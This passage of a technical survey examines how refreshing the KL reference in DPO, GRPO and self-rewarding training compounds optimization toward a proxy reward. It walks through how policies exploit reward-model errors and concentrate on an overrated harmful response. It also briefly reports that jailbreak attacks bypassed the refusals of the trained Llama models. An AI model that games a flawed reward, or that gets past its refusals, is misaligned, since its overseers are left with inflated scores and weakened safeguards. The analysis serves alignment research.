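A moving reference has a second benefit in reinforcement learning. Algorithms have to estimate action values, and the estimates contain errors. Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, showed that a KL penalty toward the previous policy implicitly averages the estimates from all rounds. Zhu, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *General Munchausen Reinforcement Learning with Tsallis Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, give the short derivation, which is the induction above with a different Q_j in each round.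 Starting from a uniform policy,

π_{k+1} ∝ exp((Q_1 + … + Q_k)/β) = exp((k/β)·Q̄_k),

where Q̄_k is the average of the k estimates.

Vieillard and colleagues proved a bound on the policy's performance that contains an average of the estimation errors instead of their accumulation. The bound also grows linearly, not quadratically, with the horizon (how far ahead rewards matter). If the errors are independent from round to round and each has a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.1 after 100 rounds.

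In practice, the errors may not be independent. *StaQ* (2025) points out that deep reinforcement learning often reuses the previous round's network and much of its data, which makes successive errors correlated. In its tests on simple environments, however, the averaged error fell below the latest error as training went on. Zhu and colleagues add that a uniform average is sensitive to outliers, so one very bad estimate can have a lasting effect.

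The averaging result applies to errors in estimating the value of a given reward, not to a reward that is wrong in the same way every time. A frozen reward model that overrates C does so by the same amount in each round, so averaging leaves the error unchanged. The factor k/β keeps growing, so the policy acts on the error more and more strongly. New reward models trained on fresh human comparisons could have errors that partly cancel. But if the comparisons come from much the same data, or people miss the same flaw every time, I expect most of the error to remain.

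### Using the data-collecting policy as the reference

Some recent methods for language models use the policy that collected the data as the reference. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a general form of this, KLPO, for training agents. An agent's episodes can last minutes, so the workers that generate them often run a checkpoint several updates old. Even with identical parameters, the generation software may assign slightly different probabilities from the training software. PPO corrects for such gaps with clipped density ratios.

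KLPO instead penalizes divergence from the sampler, μ, which is the policy that produced the response. Like the methods behind the Kimi models, it fits log density ratios to rewards by least squares, with one equation for every response:

β·log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) = r(x,y) − c(x).

KLPO fits on the sampler's own responses, so it doesn't need to multiply by a density ratio. Computing the exact c(x), which is β·log Z(x) with Z computed from μ, would require the rewards of all possible responses. KLPO therefore treats c(x) as a free intercept, whose best value is the sampler's average reward plus β·KL(μ ‖ π).

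Zhang shows that several earlier methods are special cases. REBEL subtracts the equation for one response from the equation for another response to the same prompt. The intercept cancels, as Z(x) does in DPO, leaving a regression of the difference in log-ratios on the difference in rewards. SPPO, which comes from work on preference games, uses a response's win rate in place of r. Its exact update is KLPO with the exact intercept, and its practical loss sets the intercept to 1/2.

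KLPO uses the sampler as the reference, so it needs no separate reference model, and π0 does not appear in the objective. The reference changes each time the workers receive a new checkpoint. With a constant reward and exact fits at the response level, the tilts add up as before. Old checkpoints only slow this down. If the sampler is always k updates behind, the tilt grows by 1/β every k + 1 updates.

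### What changes when the steps are not exact

Real training rarely reaches the exact solution, and Zhu and colleagues note that a network may be unable to represent it at all. Let e_j(y) be the gap in log-probability between the policy that round j produces and its exact target. After k rounds,

log π_k = log π0 + k·r/β + e_1 + … + e_k + constant.

If each round makes only half the intended change, the tilt grows by 1/(2β) per round, and the policy needs twice as many rounds to reach the same tilt. Stopping each round early therefore delays concentration on C, but prevents it only if the rounds' contributions to the tilt shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

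Other fitting errors can push the policy in directions unrelated to the reward. With a fixed reference, further training can remove such an error because the target has not moved. After a refresh, the error is part of the reference, and the KL penalty discourages the policy from undoing it. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats an incomplete fit as a drift added to the exact mirror-descent step. These effects may be large in practice, given that no smaller β matched reference resets in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments.

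Poor value estimates can also keep a policy from reaching the maximum. *Learning mirror maps in policy mirror descent* (2024) restates a bound on the average shortfall after T iterations, in which one part shrinks in proportion to 1/T and the other depends on the error in the value estimates and does not shrink with T. But a policy that falls short of the highest proxy reward is not necessarily closer to π0, or safer, because it may have moved just as far in another direction.

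### Responses that training never samples

A response with zero probability under π0 stays at zero, since multiplying zero by any tilt gives zero. This excludes very little in a language model, because the output layer gives every token some positive probability. The tilt can therefore amplify even rare responses.

Finite samples are a more serious obstacle. Shu and colleagues showed that training on a fixed set S of responses from the reference cannot reproduce the part of the target that S misses. The best policy restricted to S falls short of the penalized optimum by β·log(1/π*(S|x)), and more passes over the same data cannot reduce this loss. In the example, 100 samples from π0 would miss C about 90 percent of the time, but the loss from missing it would be only 0.006 in the first round, because C has so little probability under the first target.

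Sampling from each new policy gradually removes this obstacle. If C's probability follows the exact formula, 100 samples drawn after two rounds would have a 96 percent chance of including C. The first increase can come from the few samples that will contain C across thousands of prompts, since the network may generalize from them to the other prompts.

### How many rounds are enough

The strength of the tilt is k/β, so it depends on β as well as the number of rounds. Three rounds at β = 1 leave C at 12 percent, while a single round at β = 0.1 brings it to 99.6 percent without any refresh. But a fixed reference lets developers choose the strength in advance, whereas with refreshes the strength also depends on how long they train.

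Stopping after a set number of rounds restores a limit on total optimization. Five rounds at β = 1 have the same target as a fixed reference at β = 0.2. Developers could also stop when quality begins to fall, but they would need a quality measure that doesn't share the proxy's errors, because the proxy reward rises in every exact round. Even a good measure might detect the decline too late in the example, where expected harm rises sixfold in the first round.

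The count of rounds also has to include earlier training runs. If a team stops after three rounds, releases the model, and later uses it as both the starting point and the reference for a new run with the same reward and β, the first round of the new run is the fourth round from π0. That round raises C from 12 percent to 32 percent, but the new run's KL measurement restarts from zero.

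## Whether refreshing is more than a weaker penalty

If k refreshes at β have the same target as a single run at β/k, developers could keep the reference fixed and lower β instead. Two teams compared these options and found refreshing better, one for DPO on stored preferences and the other for reinforcement learning. The algebra describes exact solutions, while real runs stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, so these results do not contradict it. But the teams explain the advantage differently, and the later team found almost no benefit from the earlier team's method.

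### How the DPO loss goes flat

Gorbatovski and colleagues' trust-region DPO is ordinary DPO with the hard or soft refresh described earlier. They designed it to address a known problem: DPO training often lowers the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one. The loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the two. The lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset, which no labeler has compared.

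The team uses the shape of the loss to explain why training does not correct this. Let m be the margin, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Each pair's gradient and both terms of the second derivative contain the factor σ(−m), which is 0.5 at the start, when m = 0, but only 0.047 at m = 3. The team argues that if the probabilities of both responses are falling by then, the loss is too flat to reverse the trend. A hard refresh resets every margin to zero and the factor to 0.5.

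The paper notes that lowering β also keeps the loss from going flat. Suppose the two log density ratios differ by 60. At β = 0.05 the margin is 3, but at β = 0.01 it is 0.6 and the factor is 0.35. So the curvature argument alone does not show that refreshing does something a smaller β cannot.

A better reason to doubt the equivalence for DPO is that the β/k rule requires each round to have a definite solution. The three-response example had one because labelers disagreed 27 percent of the time. In most preference datasets, however, each pair has a single label. The loss for such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it, whatever the value of β. The resulting policy then depends on the optimization path and on when training stops.

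In the team's toy problem, a tiny recurrent network could produce nine sequences of actions. It learned to imitate three of them, then trained on one preference between two of those three. The loss can approach its minimum if the rejected sequence becomes rare enough relative to the chosen one, regardless of how probable the other seven are. Over 100 runs, ordinary DPO moved some probability to those seven. With a soft refresh (α = 0.6) or a hard one every 8 steps, their probability fell and the chosen sequence's rose. Refreshing changed the course of training, but this comparison doesn't establish that a smaller β would have failed.

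### Trust-region DPO on language models

The first full-scale tests used Pythia, a family of open models, at 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, on dialogue and the summarization of Reddit posts. Both methods used β = 0.05. GPT-4 compared the responses on 500 prompts for each setting. At 2.8 billion parameters, the soft refresh with α = 0.6 won 42.4 percent of dialogue comparisons and lost 32.4 percent. The hard refresh with τ = 512 won 47.4 percent of summarization comparisons and lost 42.0 percent.

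The larger models gave mixed results. Trust-region DPO won more often than it lost in eight of the twelve combinations of model size, task and kind of refresh. The soft refresh lost on both tasks at 6.9 billion parameters, and both kinds lost narrowly on summarization at 12 billion. Refreshing too often hurt performance. With τ = 64, the smallest model won 29.6 percent of dialogue comparisons and lost 51.0 percent, and with α = 0.8 it won 19 percent of summarization comparisons and lost 75 percent.

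The summarization result at τ = 512 is weaker evidence than it looks. One pass through 73,396 pairs in batches of 128 takes 573 steps, so the reference changed only once, with 61 steps left. By then the learning rate had fallen to about an eighth of its peak, so the refresh had little opportunity to change the model. The advantage was also barely significant (p = 0.049) in one of twelve settings tested on that task.

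The largest gains came from Llama 3 8B, which the team first fine-tuned on conversations and then trained on 61,135 preference pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, after correction for length, DPO won 18.2 percent of comparisons, the soft refresh (α = 0.8) 27.3 percent and the hard refresh (τ = 32) 27.7 percent. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored 15.9, the soft refresh 21.3 and the hard refresh 20.2. When training started from Meta's own chat version of the model, the AlpacaEval 2 gain shrank to about 3 points (40.3 percent for DPO, 43.5 for the soft refresh and 42.8 for the hard refresh), and the Arena-Hard differences were within the error bars.

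The DPO scores came from an earlier paper whose set-up the team had copied. The refresh settings in these headline results also did best, or nearly best, on AlpacaEval 2 itself, so the results may somewhat overstate the gap. The table shows how the first Llama model's score varied with the refresh interval. The number of refreshes follows from the 477 steps in one pass through the data.

| Refresh interval τ | Refreshes during training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, length-controlled |
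|---|---|---|
| Never (DPO) | 0 | 18.2% |
| 256 | 1 | 20.3% |
| 128 | 3 | 21.7% |
| 64 | 7 | 24.3% |
| 32 | 14 | 27.7% |
| 16 | 29 | 26.4% |

A progressively weaker penalty could produce the same pattern, with scores rising as the policy is allowed to move further from the reference and falling once it is allowed to move too far. These results show that refreshing can improve on one DPO baseline, but they don't separate the effect of refreshing from that of a smaller effective β.

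Evidence from other DPO variants is also mixed. *TUR-DPO* (2026), which weights preference pairs by how reliable they seem, compared a fixed reference with a slow moving average. The moving average scored 0.4 points higher on both grade-school mathematics (62.8 against 62.4) and open question answering (45.1 against 44.7), and was slightly better calibrated. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites another comparison, for M-DPO, in which the moving reference did better.

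### Quality at equal divergence

To test a smaller β directly, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model at several values of β, with and without refreshes. They measured each policy's KL divergence from the original checkpoint and had GPT-4 score its responses to 150 provocative prompts, on a scale of 1 to 10, for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness.

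At low divergence, the methods scored about the same. As divergence grew, ordinary DPO's scores declined sooner, while the refreshed policies reached a higher peak. The team concluded that lowering β is not enough to match refreshing.

One pair of settings comes close to a direct test of the β/k rule. Trust-region DPO at β = 0.03 ended at the same divergence from π0 as ordinary DPO at β = 0.01. A dialogue run lasts about 1,256 steps, so with τ = 512 it has three rounds, and the rule gives 0.03/3 = 0.01. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the rounds were probably too short to converge and the soft refresh also reached this divergence at the same β. Still, at equal divergence, the refreshed policies scored noticeably higher.

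Two policies can have the same KL divergence from π0 while favoring very different responses. The policies here seem to differ in how much probability they moved to responses outside the training data. The refreshed policies moved less, since both chosen and rejected responses were more likely under them. They also generally wrote shorter responses at equal divergence, so the result is unlikely to come from the judge preferring longer responses.

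These scores all come from GPT-4, and the team questions whether automatic evaluation is suitable for judging alignment methods. If GPT-4 shares an error with the preference data, a policy that exploits the error will score well. The best refreshed policies were also further from π0 than the best DPO policies, which the method allows by design.

The models with better average scores were no harder to misuse. The team attacked the Llama models with two automated methods for getting past refusals. One method succeeded on every prompt against every model, and the other method's best five templates succeeded on 98 to 100 percent of questions.

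### Resets in reinforcement learning

Ackermann and colleagues tried to measure true quality with a fixed standard, as Gao and colleagues had done. Their standard was a large reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which supplied the "gold" judgments on the Reddit summarization task. They trained a proxy on about 278,000 pairs with gold labels, then optimized policies against the proxy using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to each prompt (here eight) and compares each one's reward with the group average. The gold model then judged the policies' summaries against the dataset's reference summaries.

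The table shows win rates for two sizes each of Pythia and Qwen 2.5, another family of open models. By default, the runs with resets replaced the reference with the current policy every 200 steps.

| Model | Supervised only | DPO | Trust-region DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
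| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

GRPO did much better with resets than with a fixed reference on three of the four models, and the smaller Pythia with resets beat the larger one without them. On the strongest model, Qwen 1.5B, the two methods were nearly equal.

Trust-region DPO did slightly worse than DPO on both Pythia models and slightly better on both Qwen models, with no difference larger than 2 points. Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summarization is also one of the cases where Gorbatovski and colleagues reported a gain. The studies used different labels and judges, so this isn't an exact replication, but any benefit on this task seems to be small or sensitive to the setup.

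Ackermann and colleagues tested the weaker-penalty explanation in three ways on Pythia 1B. In one, they kept the reference fixed and swept β from 0.03 to 0.08. No value matched the resets when they plotted gold score against divergence from the initial model. The runs with resets used β values from 0.2 to 0.4, which the β/k rule converts to between 0.033 and 0.067 after six rounds, so the sweep covered the equivalent penalties.

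They also compared two individual runs, one at β = 0.3 with resets and one at β = 0.06 without. The targets should coincide after five rounds. At step 1,200, which would be the end of the sixth round, the proxy rewards were similar, as the rule predicts. But the gold reward, which the proxy was meant to represent, was much higher with resets.

The most demanding comparison kept π0 as the reference but lowered the penalty to β/i in round i. With exact solutions, this schedule and the resets have the same target in every round. The schedule clearly did better than a constant β but worse than the resets. The team thinks this is because a penalty toward the latest policy keeps the new policy near a good region found in the previous round, whereas a weaker penalty toward π0 does not.

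The schedule also tests an older reason for resetting the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) introduced resets in long training runs for reasoning because the KL term can dominate the loss and shrink the updates. If resets help mainly by preventing this, lowering β at the same points should work about as well. *Scaling Up RL* also reinitializes the optimizer state at each reset, so its results cannot show how much the new reference contributes.

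### The argument from flat optima

Ackermann and colleagues propose that resets help because they lead training to flatter optima and because the reward model is more accurate there. At a flatter optimum, small changes in the policy's parameters barely change its proxy reward.

Suppose two responses are nearly identical in meaning, but the proxy scores one far above the other, perhaps because of some odd formatting. If true quality changes only gradually between similar responses, most of that difference must be an error. A policy at a sharp peak of the proxy produces many such pairs. The team made this precise with a lower bound:

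excess loss ≥ 2·(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))²·P.

The excess loss is how much worse the proxy predicts preferences than the true reward would. P is the probability that two responses from the policy are within distance δ of each other but have proxy scores that differ by more than K. L is the fastest rate at which the true reward can change with distance, and K must exceed Lδ. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10 percent, the excess loss is at least 0.013, which is small compared with the loss of 0.69 from guessing.

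To connect flatness in parameters with flatness among responses, the proof assumes that the policy draws each response from a normal distribution with fixed variance and that the proxy reward changes smoothly. But language models choose discrete tokens, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two texts. The paper suggests measuring it by meaning, but acknowledges that in tasks such as mathematics, similar answers may still have very different true rewards because one is right and the other is wrong.

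The bound shows that sharp peaks make a proxy inaccurate, but it does not show that flat regions make it accurate. A reward model might overrate every confident, flattering answer by a similar amount, creating a broad, flat region of high scores for bad responses. The team warns that favoring flatness could then cause reward hacking and that watching the gradient would be misleading, though they did not see this in their experiments. In the running example, the argument gives a reason to expect protection from C only if C's high score is an isolated peak.

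The experiments partly support this account. In a Pythia 1B run, the size of the gradient jumped after each reset and declined once the proxy reward had leveled off. As it declined, the policy became less sensitive to random changes in its parameters, and the proxy more accurately predicted gold preferences between the policy's responses. Each new round therefore began with a more accurate proxy. Longer rounds gave a better trade-off between gold reward and divergence but took more computation. By this account, resetting as soon as the reward stalls would be too early, because the gradient shrinks mainly after the reward has stopped rising.

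The team then penalized the size of the gradient directly, without a KL term. This *gradient regularization* computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference to steer toward flatter regions. In the earlier grade-school mathematics test with a language model as judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 67.8 percent accuracy with gradient regularization, compared with 55.5 percent with the KL penalty. This is good evidence that flatness can limit reward hacking, but less direct evidence that it explains why resets work, since a reset also changes the target and the size of each step.

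The team speculates that flatness also explains why trust-region DPO gained so little in these tests. DPO uses no reward model, so it has no sharp reward-model peaks to avoid. Gorbatovski and colleagues' explanation does not apply to GRPO, which has no stored pairs of chosen and rejected responses that could lose probability together. The two accounts may describe separate effects.

*Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies a related technique, sharpness-aware minimization, to training with checkable rewards and reports that it preserves more variety in the model's responses. It builds on the same earlier result about flat rewards but does not test resets.

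### A weaker result on AlpacaFarm

The advantage of resets largely disappeared when Ackermann and colleagues moved from summaries to general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied both the preference labels and the final judgments. The team tuned the strength of each regularization method at each size and stopped runs early based on the training win rate.

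| Method | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Resets beat the fixed reference only on the smallest model, by half a point, and lost by 3.6 points on the largest. The team repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter pipeline twice, including the supervised model and the reward model. Across all three runs, the fixed reference averaged 30.4 percent and resets averaged 30.6 percent. Results for the same method varied by 13 to 20 points between runs, far more than the difference between methods.

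Resets did best in the repetition with the most accurate reward model, where they reached 42.4 percent, compared with 38.5 percent for the fixed reference. They did worse than the fixed reference in the other two repetitions. Three repetitions are too few to establish a pattern, but if resets help only when the reward model is accurate, that would matter for safety, because protection from reward hacking is most needed when the reward model is poor.

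The runs may also have been too short. The smallest and largest models trained for at most 500 steps, enough for two resets at the team's default interval, and early stopping may have prevented some of those. The summarization runs had several rounds, each long enough for the gradient to decline.

### What equal optima leave open

The β/k rule applies to exact solutions of a particular objective, and common GRPO code may optimize a different one. Developers usually estimate the KL term from sampled tokens, and GRPO implementations often put an estimator called K3 directly into the loss. K3's value is correct on average, but differentiating such an estimate does not usually give the gradient of the KL divergence, as Tang and Munos (2025) showed in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds this bias in the K3 version used for GRPO.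 According to Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, the K3 gradient is that of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π).

That divergence averages over the reference's responses instead of the policy's. It penalizes a policy for abandoning common responses but hardly at all for making a rare one common. If a whole response were a single token, the optimum would be

π(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

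where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-response example at β = 1, this gives C 45 percent after one round, compared with 0.6 percent under the exponential tilt. Two rounds give C 76 percent, while one round at β = 0.5 gives 73 percent. The β/k rule no longer holds exactly, because these factors do not multiply into another of the same form.

Ackermann and colleagues used the TRL library's standard KL estimate in the loss. If that estimate was K3, their matched runs did not have exactly the same target, and some of the gap may reflect different optima rather than different paths. The similar proxy rewards suggest that the targets were close. Repeating the runs with an unbiased gradient would show how much this matters.

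Even with identical targets, the two methods move differently on the way. Zhang and Ba analyze a reference that follows the policy as a moving average, assuming that the reward gradient g stays constant. Let h be the learning rate, α the weight of the policy in each average, and f a measure of how strongly a direction in parameter space affects the policy's output. With a fixed reference, the parameters come to rest at a distance g/(βf) from the start. With the moving average, their equations imply that the parameters never come to rest. They settle into a steady speed of

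h·g·α / (α + h·β·f) per step.

With a refreshed reference and α = 0.01, the penalty halves the speed in a direction where h·β·f = 0.01 and cuts it to a tenth where h·β·f = 0.09. It slows the directions that change the policy most, and does so throughout training. A small β with a fixed reference barely slows any direction at first, because the penalty grows only as the policy moves away from π0. Two runs with the same eventual target can therefore pass through quite different policies, and developers stop training at one of those policies before the run reaches the target.

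Moving averages also helped in Zhang and Ba's experiments, where a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to answer questions with a search engine. Its average score over seven datasets was 31.2 percent with a fixed reference and 34.8 percent with a moving average. The answers could be checked, which leaves less room for reward hacking, so this result is evidence that a moving reference can speed up or stabilize learning, but not that it keeps a policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward.

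Because the optima are equal, refreshing does not make the final target safer. With exact steps on the tilt objective, C is equally likely under refreshing and under the equivalent weaker penalty, however flat or sharp the proxy is. Any advantage of refreshing has to come from incomplete training or from a network that cannot represent the exact solution. That advantage may change with the optimizer, round length or reward model, so a team would have to measure it again for each set-up, sweeping β over the equivalent range and using a judge that does not share the proxy's errors.

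*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pre-training, advises more caution about refreshing. It describes runs in which reward and divergence from the reference keep climbing while held-out performance falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. It describes refreshing about every 100 steps as safe only for algorithms designed around a moving reference. If the reference is meant to preserve the base model's abilities, the guide recommends keeping it fixed and either raising β or stopping earlier.

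## Rounds in which the model labels its own responses

The methods above get their labels from people, a reward model or another language model. When the model under training labels its own responses, each refresh replaces the labeler along with the reference policy. An error in one round's labels then affects the model that labels the next round.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Most later work on self-labeling builds on the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). The team first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on two sets of seed data to produce a model called M1. One set has 3,200 human-written examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. The other has 1,630 examples of judging, each with a short justification and a score out of 5. A language model wrote these judgments, and the team kept those whose rankings agreed with human rankings.

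Each round then turns a model M_t into M_{t+1}:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts.
2. M_t writes four responses to each prompt.
3. M_t scores every response three times, using a prompt that awards up to five points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The three scores are averaged.
4. The responses with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair, unless they tie.
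5. DPO with β = 0.1 trains M_{t+1} on these pairs, starting from M_t. In DPO's usual set-up, the starting model is also the reference.

| Model | Self-labeled pairs in the round | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average response length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | none | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| M2 | 3,964 | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| M3 | 6,942 | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

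These win rates are not corrected for length, and M3's responses were 2.3 times as long as M1's. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that length may account for part of the gain. They also ran their own blind comparison of responses to 50 prompts, and later models again did better against the supervised baseline.

The last column is weaker evidence than it seems that self-training improves the model's judging. Agreement was 65.1 percent before the model saw any judging examples. The seed data raised it by 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-training added another 3. The test also used stored Open Assistant responses, so it did not measure how accurately M3 judges its own responses, which are much longer.

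The process also wasn't fully self-contained, because an outside model, Claude 2, compared checkpoints within each round to decide when to stop. The team ran only three iterations and did no safety evaluation. They suggested that a better judge might catch safety problems that earlier judges missed. But none of the five scoring criteria mentions harm, and a refusal to help with a dangerous request would probably earn few points.

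### Using the last round's change as the reward

DPO provides another way for a model to label its responses. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used the implicit reward in place of a judging prompt. Their method, DICE, begins with a policy π1 that has already had one round of DPO on outside labels. In each later round, the latest policy π_t writes 16 responses to a prompt and scores each one by

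β·log(π_t(y|x)/π_{t−1}(y|x)).

The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair for the next round of DPO, with π_t as both the starting point and the reference.

To see where this leads, suppose that each round exactly solves the penalized objective with this score as the reward. Then

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t·exp(log(π_t/π_{t−1})) = π_t·(π_t/π_{t−1}).

Each round repeats the previous round's change, so the tilts add up as they do with a fixed reward. In the three-response example, C again reaches 59 percent after five rounds, even though only the first round used outside labels.

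If both the score and the penalty instead keep π0 as the reference, the next policy is π0·(π_t/π0) = π_t, so the policy doesn't change. In this idealized version of DICE, the policy keeps changing only because the reference is refreshed.

In practice, DICE uses the scores only to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. It also trains for just 300 steps per round, on new responses, and using new responses seems to matter a great deal. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates. The stored pairs came from UltraFeedback, the dataset used for the models' initial DPO.

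| Training after the initial DPO | Llama 3 8B, round 1 | Llama 3 8B, round 2 | Zephyr 7B, round 1 | Zephyr 7B, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs, reference not refreshed | 20.2% | 21.0% | 13.4% | 5.0% |
| Stored pairs, reference refreshed | 22.3% | 22.5% | 13.4% | 4.6% |
| Model judges by prompt | 20.3% | 21.8% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| DICE | 25.1% | 27.6% | 19.0% | 20.7% |

The starting scores were 18.2 percent for Llama and 12.7 percent for Zephyr. Refreshing the reference on stored pairs helped Llama slightly but did not prevent Zephyr's collapse in the second round.

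DICE's gains depended on a correction for length. With the plain implicit reward, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, so Chen and colleagues subtracted a length penalty and tuned it until the average difference was near zero. When Zephyr trained for one round on its own labels alone without the penalty, its ordinary win rate rose from 10.7 to 15.4 percent, but its length-controlled win rate rose only from 12.7 to 13.3 percent. With the penalty, the length-controlled rate reached 18.9 percent. The penalty worked because the team knew about the length bias and could measure it in every response, and it would not have removed a bias they didn't know about.

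Chen and colleagues also mixed the self-labeled pairs with stored ones, and an equal mixture worked best for Zephyr. They warn that a model trained only on its own data "may keep reinforcing its current 'belief'". The stored pairs reintroduce outside information, but when the reference is refreshed, the model learns the same preferences again each round. They saw no continued improvement beyond three iterations.

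### Rewarding a response for being likely

In a simpler form of self-reward, a response's score is its own log-probability, log π_t(y|x). With π_t as the reference, the exact solution of the penalized objective is

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t·exp((log π_t)/β) = π_t^(1+1/β).

*Sharpening* a policy means raising its probabilities to a power above one and renormalizing, which makes likely responses more likely and unlikely ones less likely. After t rounds, the policy is π0 raised to the power (1 + 1/β)^t and renormalized. This power grows exponentially with t, whereas the tilt from an unchanging reward grows linearly.

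Sharpening can protect against C or entrench it, depending on the starting point, and no outside reward checks the result. From π0 with β = 1, one round of self-reward raises A (the ordinary response) from 90 to 98.8 percent, and C almost disappears. If the developers instead run five rounds on the flawed proxy first, C is at 59 percent when they switch to self-reward, and it rises to 69, 83 and 96 percent over the next three rounds.

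Keeping the reference fixed does not always prevent this, because the scoring policy can change too. The table gives the exponent on π0 after t exact rounds.

| Policy that scores | Reference | Power of π0 | At β = 2, t = 5 | At β = 0.1, t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | π0 | 1 + 1/β | 1.5 | 11 |
| π0 | Latest | 1 + t/β | 3.5 | 31 |
| Latest | π0 | 1 + 1/β + … + 1/β^t | 2.0 | 1,111 |
| Latest | Latest | (1 + 1/β)^t | 7.6 | 1,331 |

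When the latest policy scores the responses, a fixed reference keeps the power below a limit, β/(β − 1), only if β is greater than 1. At β = 0.1, the policy sharpens almost as fast with a fixed reference as with a moving one. A lasting limit at such a small β also requires a fixed judge.

### A guarantee about confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this log-probability version. In each round, the method samples n pairs of responses from π_t and fits the new policy by least squares, so that the difference in β·log(π/π_t) between the two responses in each pair matches their difference in log π_t.

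Their main theorem concerns the final policy's own most likely response to each prompt. After T rounds, the share of prompts on which that response has a probability of 1 − δ or less is, with high probability, at most about

(1/(γδ√n))·[ 1/√c + √κ0/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ],

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here κ0 is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability that π0 gives its most likely response. It is large when the initial model is unsure. The theorem also assumes that:

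- the model class contains the exact solution of the penalized objective;
- β is at most of order 1/√n;
- on every prompt and in every round, the policy gives its most likely response a probability of at least c;
- the log-probability of that response always exceeds the runner-up's by at least γ.

The condition on β implies very strong sharpening. With 10,000 pairs and a constant of 1, β is 0.01, and an exact round raises the policy to the power 101.

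Fu and colleagues also proved that a single round can fail on a share of prompts that grows with √(κ0/n). In their account, further rounds overcome a poor start because the term containing κ0 shrinks exponentially with T. But c also covers the initial policy, so κ0 is at most 1/c. The second term in the brackets therefore never exceeds the first, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound.

The bound is also very loose for long responses. If the most likely response has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, c is at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. If we set γδ = 1 and ignore the omitted factors, n must exceed a billion before the bound drops below 100 percent.

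The theorem bounds the policy's confidence, not the quality of its responses. A policy that concentrates on C satisfies it as well as one that concentrates on B. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds do not aim to fit an outside preference, yet they describe the process as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. But if the most likely response reflects a bias, the theorem describes how the policy becomes more confident in that response.

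### Length also grows with an outside labeler

Longer responses alone do not show that a self-judge has gone wrong. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found the same growth with PairRM, a separate reward model that stayed fixed. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback prompts. The trained model's responses averaged 1,623 characters when PairRM ranked stored responses from other models, and 2,198 when it ranked the model's own responses. Iterative training improved benchmark scores further but made the length problem worse.

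Shen and colleagues hypothesize that the similarity of self-generated responses is to blame. The chosen and rejected responses had a similarity of 0.86 when the model wrote both, compared with 0.64 for stored pairs, on a scale where identical texts score 1. They suggest that a reward model has trouble ranking such close alternatives, but the DPO loss pushes their probabilities apart anyway.

Their remedy changes the loss for each pair to

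−log σ( β·(s_θ − (1 + α)·s_ref) ),

where s is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, under the policy (s_θ) or the reference (s_ref). Ordinary DPO has α = 0. If the preferences match a reward r, the exact solution is

π ∝ π_ref^(1+α)·exp(r/β),

so the remedy itself sharpens the reference. In the team's data, longer responses had lower log-probabilities (a correlation of −0.69), which may be why the new loss kept responses shorter. With a refresh after every round, the sharpening compounds to a power of (1 + α)^k after k rounds. It also multiplies the reward that earlier rounds have built into the reference, so the total tilt grows faster than under ordinary DPO.

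Shen and colleagues also compared labelers in a single round of training, where an outside judge helped only if it was a good one. Training on PairRM's labels gave a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 23.9 percent, compared with 21.0 percent for the model's own labels and 20.5 percent for labels from Mixtral 8x7B, another language model.

### Checking the judge against itself

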